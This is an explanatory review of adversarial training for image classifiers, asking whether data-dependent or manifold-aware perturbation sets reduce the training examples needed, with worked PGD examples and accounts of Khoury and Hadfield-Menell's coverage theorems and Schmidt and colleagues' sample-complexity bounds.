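# Can data-dependent or manifold-aware perturbation sets make adversarial training sample efficient?

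## Adversarial training, perturbation sets and the need for data

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. It trains the model on the worst altered version of each example, whereas ordinary training uses the examples unaltered. The allowed changes make up the perturbation set, which usually includes every change up to a fixed size. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers and concluded that a model that is both accurate and robust needs more training examples than one that is only accurate. Researchers disagree about whether a perturbation set based on the data would reduce the number of examples needed, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a reduction.

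Adversarial training is needed because of adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that an optimisation procedure could turn a correctly classified image into a misclassified one by changes too small to see. Random changes do far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier recognised 51% of digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but none of the digits that the procedure had altered.

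Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple account of the difference in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. Moving every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel moves only slightly, whereas random changes mostly cancel. The error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could move by a quarter of its range.

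### The min-max objective

The perturbation set U(x) of an input x is the set of altered inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains every point within a radius ε of x. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, while the L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L-infinity ball is a square in two dimensions and a hypercube in more. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the public leaderboard RobustBench uses an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). This L-infinity radius lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

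Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The expectation is over the data distribution, which the training examples approximate. The inner maximum is the highest loss an adversary can cause by choosing a point in the perturbation set. The outer minimum is over θ, so the trainer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

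No formula gives the worst point for a neural network, so the adversary has to search for it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches in small steps. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with the input, moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, and returns it to the nearest permitted point if the move took it outside the perturbation set.

Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4), with the label +1, and a model that answers +1 when the score 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The score is 0.6, so the model is right. Let the perturbation set be the L-infinity ball of radius 0.25 and let each step change each pixel by 0.1. To lower the score, the adversary reduces the first pixel and raises the second:

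- After one step the image is (0.4, 0.5) and the score 0.3.
- After two steps it is (0.3, 0.6) and the score 0.
- A third step gives (0.2, 0.7), which is 0.3 away from the original in each coordinate and so outside the ball. Projection returns it to the corner (0.25, 0.65), where the score is −0.15 and the model is wrong.

In the outer step, the trainer changes the weights to lower the loss at the corner instead of at x. With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, one update moves the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.13, −0.65) and raises the score at the corner to 0.11. Neither weight has changed sign, so that corner is still the worst point of the ball, and since its score is now positive, the model labels the whole ball correctly. Training repeats both steps over all the examples, searching again each time because the worst point can move as the model changes.

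With a linear model, one step of 0.25 would have reached the same corner. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the extra steps matter. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on single images and found that the many different maxima had very similar losses. They take this as evidence that the search seldom misses a point with much higher loss. This evidence covers only attacks that follow gradients, and does not rule out a rare bad point that no gradient leads to.

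Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test examples. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers can't check every point of a ball in thousands of dimensions, so they run attacks and report the share of examples the model still classifies correctly, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per example. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean examples, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Later models have reached higher robust accuracy. The ten RobustBench leaderboard models that *Auto-ART* (2026) examined range from 43.21% to 70.69% at the same radius.

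Much of the shortfall appears between training and test data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set fully, even under attack. On the test set, its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower, at 47%, while its clean accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% robust test accuracy, with little gap between training and test. The CIFAR-10 gap suggests that the network learned to resist attacks on its training examples but had too little data to generalise to new ones.

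The theoretical measure of this need is sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a stated error with high probability. It depends on the learner, the perturbation set and the range of data distributions considered. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the perturbation set. Their learner takes a vote among many robustly trained models. Because the theorem compares only worst cases, it does not rule out particular distributions on which ordinary learning is very easy and robust learning is not. Schmidt and colleagues had already constructed such a distribution.

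### The surface on which the data lie

Proposals to replace the ball are based on where data lie in the input space. Nearly all arrays of pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Under the manifold hypothesis, data lie on or near a smooth surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the input space. The manifold's dimension k is called the intrinsic dimension. If the input space has d dimensions, the codimension is d − k.

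A data manifold can be like a bent wire in a room. The room has three dimensions, and a point on the wire can move only forwards or backwards along it, so k is 1 and the codimension is 2. If the wire has a coat of insulation of thickness ε, the wire and coat together form the tubular neighbourhood, which contains all the points within ε of the manifold and is three-dimensional. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) uses this neighbourhood to define full robustness. If one class of data lies on a red wire and another on a blue one, a fully robust classifier must label all of the red wire's insulation red and all of the blue wire's blue, which is possible as long as the two coats do not touch. The training examples are beads on the wires, and norm balls are spheres around the beads.

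Images have a far higher codimension than the wire. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) puts the dimension of natural images at about 10 by one estimator and about 24 by another. The codimension exceeds 3,000 on either estimate.

A data-dependent perturbation set has a shape or size computed from the data, so it differs between examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the Voronoi cell, the region of input space closer to one training example than to any other. When training examples lie close together on the data manifold, each cell is short along the manifold and long in the directions away from it. This approach doesn't require choosing a radius. Other proposals keep the ball but let its radius vary by example.

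A manifold-aware perturbation set is a data-dependent set shaped by an estimate of the data manifold. The most common kind consists of on-manifold examples, which are adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. Since the true manifold is unknown, researchers usually make these examples with a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the latent code) into an image. They perturb the code instead of the pixels. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish moves along the manifold from moves at right angles to it. In the wire example, the first is a slide to a nearby point on the wire, and the second is a step straight out into the insulation.

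### Training against one set, testing against another

The perturbation set used to train a model, called the training set of perturbations here, can differ from the one used to evaluate it. The evaluation adversary is the perturbation set and attack applied to the trained model. In the two-pixel example, training made the whole ball of radius 0.25 safe, but an evaluation adversary with radius 0.30 can still lower the score to about −0.03, so the model fails.

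Real networks fail in the same way, and more abruptly. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, where it withstood their strongest attack on 89.3% of test digits. At a radius of 0.4, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured 2.6%. Changing the norm can do similar damage. In an earlier paper, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that another group's L2 attacks reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity-trained model to 35%. They do not consider this a defect of the training. The decision boundary that best resists attacks in one norm generally differs from the one that best resists attacks in another, and the model was trained against L-infinity perturbations.

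A researcher can therefore train with Voronoi cells and test with norm balls, or train with norm balls and test with on-manifold examples. A claim that a new perturbation set "improves robustness" means little unless the reader knows which adversary the evaluation used.

### Three meanings of "sample efficient"

To call a perturbation set sample efficient is to claim that training on it needs fewer labelled examples to reach the same result. There are three candidates for the result:

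1. the same clean accuracy;
2. the same robust accuracy against a norm ball;
3. the same robust accuracy against the data-dependent set itself.

Adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues lowered the clean error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84% by training on one-step adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A method that recovers some of that lost accuracy with the same data is more sample efficient for clean accuracy, but it may have given up robustness to do so.

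The easiest way to reduce the data needed for robustness to a new perturbation set is to shrink the set. In the limit, each set holds only the example itself, and robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. Even a set that reaches in every relevant direction may protect against less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in the plane where all the data lie on a line segment of length 1 and share a single label. The classifier's boundary stays well away from the segment except at n narrow dips, where it comes within ε/2, half the perturbation radius. With a radius of 0.1 and 100 dips, an adversary who can only move along the segment never succeeds, and one who can only move at right angles to it succeeds on 1% of the points. The classifier therefore looks almost perfect against both manifold-based sets, but an adversary who can use the full ball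 succeeds on every point, because a slanting move from anywhere on the segment reaches a dip.

None of these savings is in computation. Seven PGD steps need seven extra gradient computations before each weight update, so an update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. Using one step instead of seven greatly reduces computation but leaves the number of training examples unchanged. Mądry and colleagues also found that, at large radii, networks trained on one-step adversarial examples had no robustness to PGD. Voronoi cells may increase computation, since they add a search for each example's nearest neighbours in the other classes.

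In theory, too, a learner can need few examples but many runs of adversarial training. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training as a procedure that picks, from a fixed class of models, the one with the fewest robust errors on the training data. For some very simple classes, every learner that must output a single member of the class fails. A majority vote among many runs of the procedure succeeds with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. For some classes, though, the number of runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension. At VC dimension 10 it can take at least 2,047 runs, and more data cannot reduce that number for a learner that relies on the procedure alone.

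Researchers have taken three positions on sample efficiency. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the norm ball uses samples inefficiently, because balls around the training examples cover so little of the tubular neighbourhood when the codimension is high. A second position, that the threat model and the data determine how many samples are needed, draws on Schmidt and colleagues, whose lower bound for one simple distribution applies to every learning algorithm. Others prefer to keep the norm ball and enlarge the training set, with synthetic images if necessary. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites substantial gains from this approach.

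## The argument that norm balls waste samples

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that norm balls waste samples because an attacker may alter any new input by up to ε, while adversarial training checks only balls around the training examples. The trainer has to add examples wherever the balls leave part of the tubular neighbourhood uncovered. In their 2018 and 2019 papers, they compare this approach with the much older nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example. Their main theorem is that, for some data, training with balls needs exponentially more examples than nearest neighbour does.

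### The decision axis and its reach

If each class lies on its own manifold and these manifolds do not touch, nearly every point in the input space is closer to one class than to any other. The decision axis is the set of remaining points, where two or more classes tie for nearest. For two circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 3, it is the circle of radius 2. For two parallel planes, it is the plane halfway between them.

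Every path from one class to another crosses the decision axis, so the axis can serve as a classifier's boundary, and it is as far from the data as a boundary can be. A support vector machine draws the maximum-margin line between two groups of points, and the decision axis generalises that line to data of any curvature.

The reach r is the shortest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis. It is 1 for the two circles and for two planes at distance 2. As long as ε is smaller than r, the tubular neighbourhoods of different classes do not cross the axis, and at least one fully robust classifier exists. Once ε exceeds r, the neighbourhoods overlap somewhere, and no classifier can label the overlap correctly for both classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that ε is below r. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2023) instead allows large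 radii but confines the adversary to points in both the ball and the Voronoi cell, so a real example of another class cannot count as a perturbation.

The axis depends on the norm because the closest point does. The 2018 paper derives the axis for two concentric spheres. Under L2, it is the sphere midway between them. Under L-infinity, the growing ball is a hypercube whose corners reach the outer sphere early, so parts of the axis lie closer to the inner sphere. With radii of 1 and 3, the paper's formula puts part of the L-infinity axis within an L2 distance of 0.26 of the inner sphere in 100 dimensions, and within 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The L2 axis is at a distance of 1 in both cases. A network that learned the L-infinity axis perfectly would therefore be vulnerable to small L2 attacks.

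### The ball learner

Proving anything about adversarial training requires a definition of what it achieves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an idealised learner that takes a training set and returns a model that gives every point in the ball of radius r around a training example the same label as that example. The definition does not constrain the model's labels outside these balls.

This definition uses a larger radius, r, than the usual choice of ε, the radius at which the evaluation adversary works. With balls of radius ε, no finite training set could guarantee full robustness on a flat manifold. Moving a distance ε perpendicular to the manifold, from any point on it that isn't a training example, gives a point more than ε from every example, however close the nearest one is. Balls of radius r can cover such points if the examples are close enough, and r is also the largest radius at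 which balls from different classes can never conflict.

The definition also assumes that training leaves no errors in any ball, which requires a large enough model. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so when the input has two dimensions, its decision boundary consists of straight segments. It needs at least 3 segments to separate the circles of radii 1 and 3. By the 2018 paper's formula, it needs at least 4 to withstand perturbations of 0.5, 8 for 0.9 and 23 for 0.99, because the boundary has to fit into a thinner ring as the perturbations grow. For concentric spheres in d dimensions, the number of linear pieces needed grows exponentially with d once the permitted gap is thin enough. More training data cannot reduce the model size this requires.

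### How dense the training set has to be

Sampling density is measured with a δ-cover, a finite set of points on the data manifold such that every point of the manifold is within distance δ of at least one of them. A smaller δ means a denser set. The 2018 and 2019 papers analyze how large δ can be before each learner's guarantee on the tubular neighbourhood fails.

Let q be any point in the tubular neighbourhood of a class, and let p be the closest point to q on that class's manifold. Then q and p are at most ε apart.

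1. A straight line from p to any point z of another class crosses the decision axis. The crossing is at least r from p and at least r from z, so p and z are at least 2r apart. Since q is within ε of p, it is at least 2r − ε from z.
2. The cover has a training example x within δ of p. Hence q is at most ε + δ from x, which has the right label.
3. Nearest neighbour is right about q if x is closer than any example of another class. This holds when ε + δ is less than 2r − ε, which means that δ is less than 2(r − ε).
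4. The ball learner is certain to be right about q only if q lies in the ball around some example of its own class. This holds when ε + δ is at most r, which means that δ is at most r − ε.

Nearest neighbour therefore works with gaps twice as wide, because it requires only that the right example be closer than the wrong ones, while the ball learner requires it to be within a fixed distance. The argument holds in any norm and for manifolds of any shape.

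The gap between the two sufficient conditions does not yet prove that norm balls waste samples. On many manifolds a sparser training set would also work, and the gap could come from loose reasoning about one of the conditions. The papers therefore give an example in which the conditions are exact.

### Two parallel sheets

The example consists of two flat sheets of dimension k in a d-dimensional space. On the first sheet, the first k coordinates each range over a fixed interval and the rest are 0. The second sheet is a copy of the first with the last coordinate equal to 2. The decision axis lies halfway between them, and r is 1.

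If the sheet is flat, with q at height ε above p and x at distance δ from p along the sheet, the two displacements are at right angles. By Pythagoras, q is √(ε² + δ²) from x, which is less than ε + δ.

For nearest neighbour, the most dangerous example of the other class is straight above q at a distance of 2 − ε. The condition is √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 2 − ε. Squaring both sides and cancelling ε² gives δ² ≤ 4 − 4ε, or

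$$\delta_{\text{nn}} \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For the ball learner, q has to be within 1 of x, so √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1 and

$$\delta_{\text{ball}} \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

Neither limit can be relaxed. With wider gaps, a badly placed example on the second sheet can be the closest one to q, and nearest neighbour gets q wrong. For the ball learner, q then lies outside every ball and the model is free to mislabel it. (The proof takes q to be directly above or below its sheet. Just past the rim, the sideways part of the perturbation can add to δ, so a training set would need some extra examples there.)

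The remaining step turns distances into numbers of examples. Halving δ halves the spacing in each of k directions, which multiplies the number of examples by 2ᵏ. In general, the smallest δ-cover has a size proportional to 1/δᵏ. Since 1 − ε² equals (1 − ε)(1 + ε), the ratio of the two training sets is

$$\frac{n_{\text{ball}}}{n_{\text{nn}}} = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}\right)^{k} = \left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)^{k}.$$

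The ratio falls from 2ᵏ when ε is close to 0 to 2^(k/2) when ε is close to 1, so it is exponential in k at every radius. At ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour needs δ = 1.41 and the ball learner needs δ = 0.87, so the ratio is about 1.63ᵏ. The ball learner therefore needs about 135 times as many examples for k = 10, near the lower of the two estimates for natural images, and about 129,000 times as many for k = 24, near the higher estimate. Natural images do not lie on flat sheets, so these figures only show how fast the formula grows.

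The 2018 paper states the ratio as at least 2^(k/2) and treats the constants in the two counts as cancelling. The 2019 paper claims only that the ratio is of that order. The weaker wording is safer, because the balls in a cover have to overlap and the edges of the sheets affect the two counts differently. The difference does not overturn the conclusion, because the overlap contributes a factor that is small compared with 2^(k/2) when k is large. *Covering large-dimensional Euclidean spaces by random translates of a given convex body* (2025) gives the known limits on this overlap. In a high dimension k, any cover places each point inside at least about 0.22k balls on average, and the best known covers average about (k ln k)/2.

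### The guarantee for PLANES

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a data set called PLANES from the case k = 2, with two square sheets of side 20 placed 2 apart in a space that can have any number of extra dimensions. The training examples are at the vertices of a square grid with a spacing of √2, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 on each sheet and 450 in all. The points farthest from any example are the centres of the grid squares, at a distance of 1, so the training set is a 1-cover. All the test examples are at these centres, which are the hardest places.

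A ball of radius 1 around a grid corner just reaches the centre of each adjoining square, so a test example at a centre leaves every ball as soon as an adversary lifts it off the sheet. The ball learner's guarantee on this data therefore holds only at ε = 0, so it covers only the unperturbed sheets. For nearest neighbour, the condition with δ = 1 gives a guarantee up to ε = 0.75.

The 2018 paper also used two denser versions of the grid. The guaranteed radii below are calculated from the two conditions, without accounting for the rims of the sheets.

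| Training examples | δ | Ball learner correct up to ε = | Nearest neighbour correct up to ε = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 6,498 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In two dimensions the difference soon becomes small. To match nearest neighbour's 0.75, the ball learner needs δ = 0.66, which a grid of 968 examples provides, little more than twice 450. The exponential saving requires a large k, so it cannot appear in PLANES, where k = 2.

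Nearest neighbour also does better on PLANES than its guarantee. The limit of 0.75 covers the case where an example of the other class lies directly above the centre of a grid square. If the two sheets carry the same grid, each example instead lies directly opposite one of the other class, and the Voronoi cells are square columns that meet halfway between the sheets. Nearest neighbour then correctly classifies every point less than 1 above its sheet. This agrees with the 2018 paper, which reports that nearest neighbour made no errors on PLANES at any radius or codimension tested.

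A Voronoi cell that is narrow along the sheet and long at right angles to it fits the tubular neighbourhood, while a ball is equally wide in every direction. Even when examples are packed closely enough for their cells to be narrow, their balls can leave points above the gaps between examples uncovered. For this reason, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the adversary search the Voronoi cell instead of the ball.

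### How much of the neighbourhood the balls fill

A second theorem measures the same shortfall by volume. Place a ball of radius ε around each of n training examples on a manifold of dimension k, and let V be the manifold's own k-dimensional volume (its length for k = 1, its area for k = 2). The share of the tubular neighbourhood that lies inside the balls is at most

$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon^{k}}{V}\cdot\frac{\omega_{d}}{\omega_{d-k}},$$

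where ωₘ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions (2 for m = 1, π for m = 2 and 4π/3 for m = 3).

The proof takes the ratio of two volumes, that of the balls and that of the tubular neighbourhood. The balls together fill at most n times the volume of a single ball, and less if they overlap. In the insulated wire example, the insulation has a circular cross-section at each point of the wire, and its volume is the area of that circle times the wire's length. In d dimensions, the cross-section is a ball of dimension d − k, and its volume times V gives the volume of the neighbourhood, apart from what extends past the ends. The theorem requires ε to be small enough that cross-sections at different points do not intersect.

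As the codimension d − k grows, the ratio of the two unit-ball volumes shrinks roughly as (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), so for a fixed training set, the fraction of the neighbourhood that the balls cover tends to zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell infer that the adversary in ball-based training searches only a negligible part of the region the classifier has to get right.

For k = 2 the bound simplifies to 2πε²n/(dV). PLANES has 450 examples and a total area of 800, so at ε = 1 the bound is about 3.53/d. The balls therefore fill at most 29% of the tubular neighbourhood in codimension 10, where d is 12, and at most 0.7% in codimension 500. In codimension 1 the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. These figures are calculated from the theorem, not measured.

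Volume is a poor guide to how far an adversary must go, so a share of 0.7% is less damaging than it sounds. In codimension 500, balls of radius 1 around the 6,498 examples of the densest PLANES grid fill at most 10% of the neighbourhood of radius 1. Yet away from the rims they contain the entire neighbourhood of radius 0.968, as the table's last row implies. Both are true because nearly all the volume of a ball in 500 dimensions lies just beneath its surface. The neighbourhood of radius 0.968 takes up about one ten-millionth of the neighbourhood of radius 1. A trainer who cares about perturbations up to 0.968 has full protection, and the unfilled volume lies beyond that distance.

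The proof that balls need more examples also doesn't depend on codimension. The two limits on δ depend only on ε, and the size of a cover depends on δ and k, so adding a thousand empty dimensions to PLANES changes neither count. Codimension affects the count only when balls of a given radius must fill the whole neighbourhood of that radius around the manifold. For that task, another theorem in the 2018 paper gives a lower bound that grows as (d − k)^(k/2). By this bound, a single PLANES sheet in codimension 500 needs at least 32,000 balls of radius 1 to fill its neighbourhood of radius 1, wherever their centres are, although 225 are enough to cover the sheet itself.

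The volume theorem supports a broader claim in the two papers, that high codimension is a main source of adversarial examples because it offers so many directions off the data manifold. As evidence, the 2018 paper trained ordinary networks on two concentric circles and measured the direction of one-step adversarial perturbations. In codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% were, but that figure is uninformative because more than 99% of random directions would be too.

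Later work gives codimension a smaller role in explaining adversarial vulnerability. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that codimension cannot be a full explanation, because other researchers have found adversarial examples on the data manifold, where it plays no role. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found experimentally that input dimension matters. But its data violated key assumptions of existing geometric theories, and it concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone may be insufficient to explain the vulnerability.

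### What the theorem assumes about learners and data

The lower bound for balls applies to the worst model that meets the definition of a ball learner, which could label every ball correctly and everything else wrongly. Nearest neighbour also meets the definition. If a point is within r of a training example, step 1 of the proof puts it at least r from every other class, so nearest neighbour gives it that example's label (ties aside). The theorem therefore compares the worst model that is correct on the balls with a good model that is also correct on them. It proves that correctness on the balls is not enough to ensure robustness. It does not establish how many examples a particular learner trained on balls, such as a neural network, would need, because that depends on how the learner labels points between the balls.

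On the two sheets, a linear classifier that maximises its margin needs only two training examples, one directly above the other. Its boundary, halfway between them, is the decision axis, so the classifier is robust at every radius below 1 for any k and d. The exponential counts are therefore specific to the two learners, and the sheets themselves are an easy problem. A lower bound that applies to every learner, like that of Schmidt and colleagues, is a stronger claim.

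The number of examples nearest neighbour needs is also exponential in k. The 2018 paper's grid construction needs (w√k/2δ)ᵏ examples for a sheet of width w. With k = 10, a width of 20 as in PLANES, and ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour needs about 3 × 10¹³ examples per sheet and the ball learner about 4 × 10¹⁵. A grid uses more examples than necessary, but a volume argument shows that any arrangement that gives nearest neighbour its guarantee needs at least about 10¹¹. The saving by a factor of 135 is large, but the guarantee is still far out of reach in this example, given that CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

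Both counts assume that the examples are in the best positions. Real examples arrive at random and leave gaps. If each new example were equally likely to fall in any of 225 equal squares, it would take about 1,350 draws on average before every square had one. The theorem also requires a correct label at every point of the tubular neighbourhood, whereas sample complexity usually allows a small error rate and a small chance of failure. The 135 is therefore a ratio between the sizes of two perfect covers. It doesn't measure how much data either method would need for, say, 95% robust accuracy, which neither paper calculates.

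The assumptions about the data are also strict. The classes must lie on separate manifolds with a gap between them, and every point must have one certain label. The 2018 paper relaxes one assumption by letting training examples lie up to τ away from the manifold. Nearest neighbour then keeps its guarantee as long as δ is at most 2(r − ε) − τ. With r = 1, ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the largest permitted δ falls from 1 to 0.8, so the guarantee still holds under modest noise in the positions of examples.

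Label noise is harder to accommodate. A single mislabelled example gives its whole Voronoi cell the wrong label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a result by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri that, when true labels are uncertain, a nearest-neighbour vote is robust if the number of neighbours is of order √(dn log n), but not if it is small and fixed. For CIFAR-10, that is about 41,000 neighbours before any constant factor, which is most of the training set.

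## The argument that the threat and the data fix the cost

The coverage theorems count the examples that two particular learners need. Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples any learner needs, however it trains. They fixed the evaluation adversary as an L-infinity ball, chose a simple data distribution, and proved that every learner fails below a certain number of examples. If real data resemble that distribution, a better perturbation set for training cannot remove the need for extra examples to achieve robustness.

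### Two overlapping clouds

Schmidt and colleagues draw each example from one of two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input x is yμ plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector μ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). With that much noise in high dimensions, a single coordinate is almost useless for telling the classes apart, so a classifier has to combine many of them.

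A simple classifier averages yx over the training examples to get a weight vector w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x. With one training example, w is μ plus noise, so the score w·x for a new positive input is about μ·μ = d. The score differs from d mainly because the noise in w multiplies the noise in x, which adds a random sum of typical size σ²√d. If σ = c·d^(1/4), this sum is about c²d, which is well below d when c is small. One example is therefore enough for a clean error below 1%.

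As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, an L-infinity adversary can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With few examples the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 0.8σd/√n, because averaging n examples divides the noise by √n. The classifier withstands the attack if the loss of 0.8εσd/√n is smaller than d, so it needs roughly

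$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 .$$

When σ grows as d^(1/4), this number grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, then 64ε²√d examples give a robust error of at most 1% for any radius ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. At smaller radii, one example is enough.

The following figures, calculated from the model, are for a radius of 0.25, a quarter of the typical size of a coordinate of μ.

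| Dimensions | σ | Clean error, one example | Robust error, one example | Examples for robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.004% | 53% | 3 |
| 100 million | 50 | 0.003% | nearly 100% | 117 |

Clean classification is equally easy in both rows, but robust classification needs three times as many examples as clean classification in the first row and over a hundred times as many in the second.

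### Why the lower bound applies to every learner

The averaging classifier might be a poor choice, so Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for all learners. They assume that each coordinate of μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and that the learner sees n examples.

1. The examples narrow down μ without determining it. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate is a vector m, equal to n/(σ² + n) times the average of yx.
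2. Given the examples, a new positive input comes from a Gaussian cloud centred on m, and a new negative input from a cloud of the same shape centred on −m.
3. The adversary subtracts m from every positive input and adds it to every negative one, which the L-infinity ball permits if no coordinate of m exceeds ε. Both clouds are now centred on zero and are identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
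4. A coordinate of m has a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. With high probability they all stay within ε as long as n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d).

Below that number of examples, the expected robust error of every learner is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The proof allows the learner to be any function that turns n examples into a classifier. The bound holds whether the learner trains on norm balls, Voronoi cells, on-manifold examples or unaltered data, because the adversary's shift m depends only on the examples. So if the evaluation adversary uses an L-infinity ball, no choice of perturbation set for training can beat the bound.

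The averaging classifier doesn't use adversarial training, yet its sample count is within a factor of a constant times log d of the lower bound. This leaves little room for any perturbation set to save samples in the Gaussian model. In the case with 100 million dimensions, the theorem implies that any learner given four examples has a robust error of at least 48%. The best possible learner therefore needs between 5 and 117 examples.

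The bound describes how the number of examples required grows with dimension, but it is too loose to estimate that number for ordinary images. In the case with 10,000 dimensions, it does not rule out success with one example, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues also give two reasons the result might not carry over to real images. The noise might be much smaller than the model assumes. The number of examples the bound requires is proportional to ε²σ², so the requirement disappears when σ is about 1. The learner might also have prior information about μ, whereas the theorem averages over every direction μ could take.

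The second possibility matters for data-dependent perturbation sets. A set computed from the n training examples adds no information to them, so the bound still applies. A set shaped by a generative model trained on other images could add information about μ, and the theorem does not rule out that this would reduce the number of training examples needed. Unlabelled examples could also add information about μ.

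### Binary data and thresholding

Changing the data distribution can remove the need for extra training examples to achieve robustness, even against the same adversary. In the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and each class has its own corner of the d-dimensional hypercube. Each coordinate of an example matches its class's corner with probability 1/2 + τ. With 10,000 coordinates and τ = 0.13, each coordinate matches only 63% of the time, but a single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

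Linear classifiers have much the same difficulty here as in the Gaussian model. At radii around τ, the number of examples they need grows roughly as √d. Beyond 3τ, which is 0.39 in this case, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, no matter how many examples or which perturbations are used in training.

The model can solve this problem by replacing each coordinate with +1 if it is at least 0 and with −1 otherwise before classifying. An adversary with a radius below 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so this step restores the original input. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% at every radius below 1.

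Thresholding moves an input to the nearest corner of the hypercube, much as the nearest-neighbour rule moves it to the nearest training example, but the corners include every possible clean input, not just those in the training set. This knowledge of where the data lie is built into the model. Adversarial training would add nothing, because the thresholded model treats every point of the ball as the original example.

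### The experiments on dataset size

Schmidt and colleagues then measured how accuracy changes with the number of training images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. They trained networks on a series of subsets, each containing the previous one, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and test radius, they recorded the best accuracy over several training radii and, on some datasets, several network sizes.

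On all three datasets, a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than the same level of clean accuracy. The difference is clearest on SVHN, which is large enough for the curves to level off. Clean accuracy there reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

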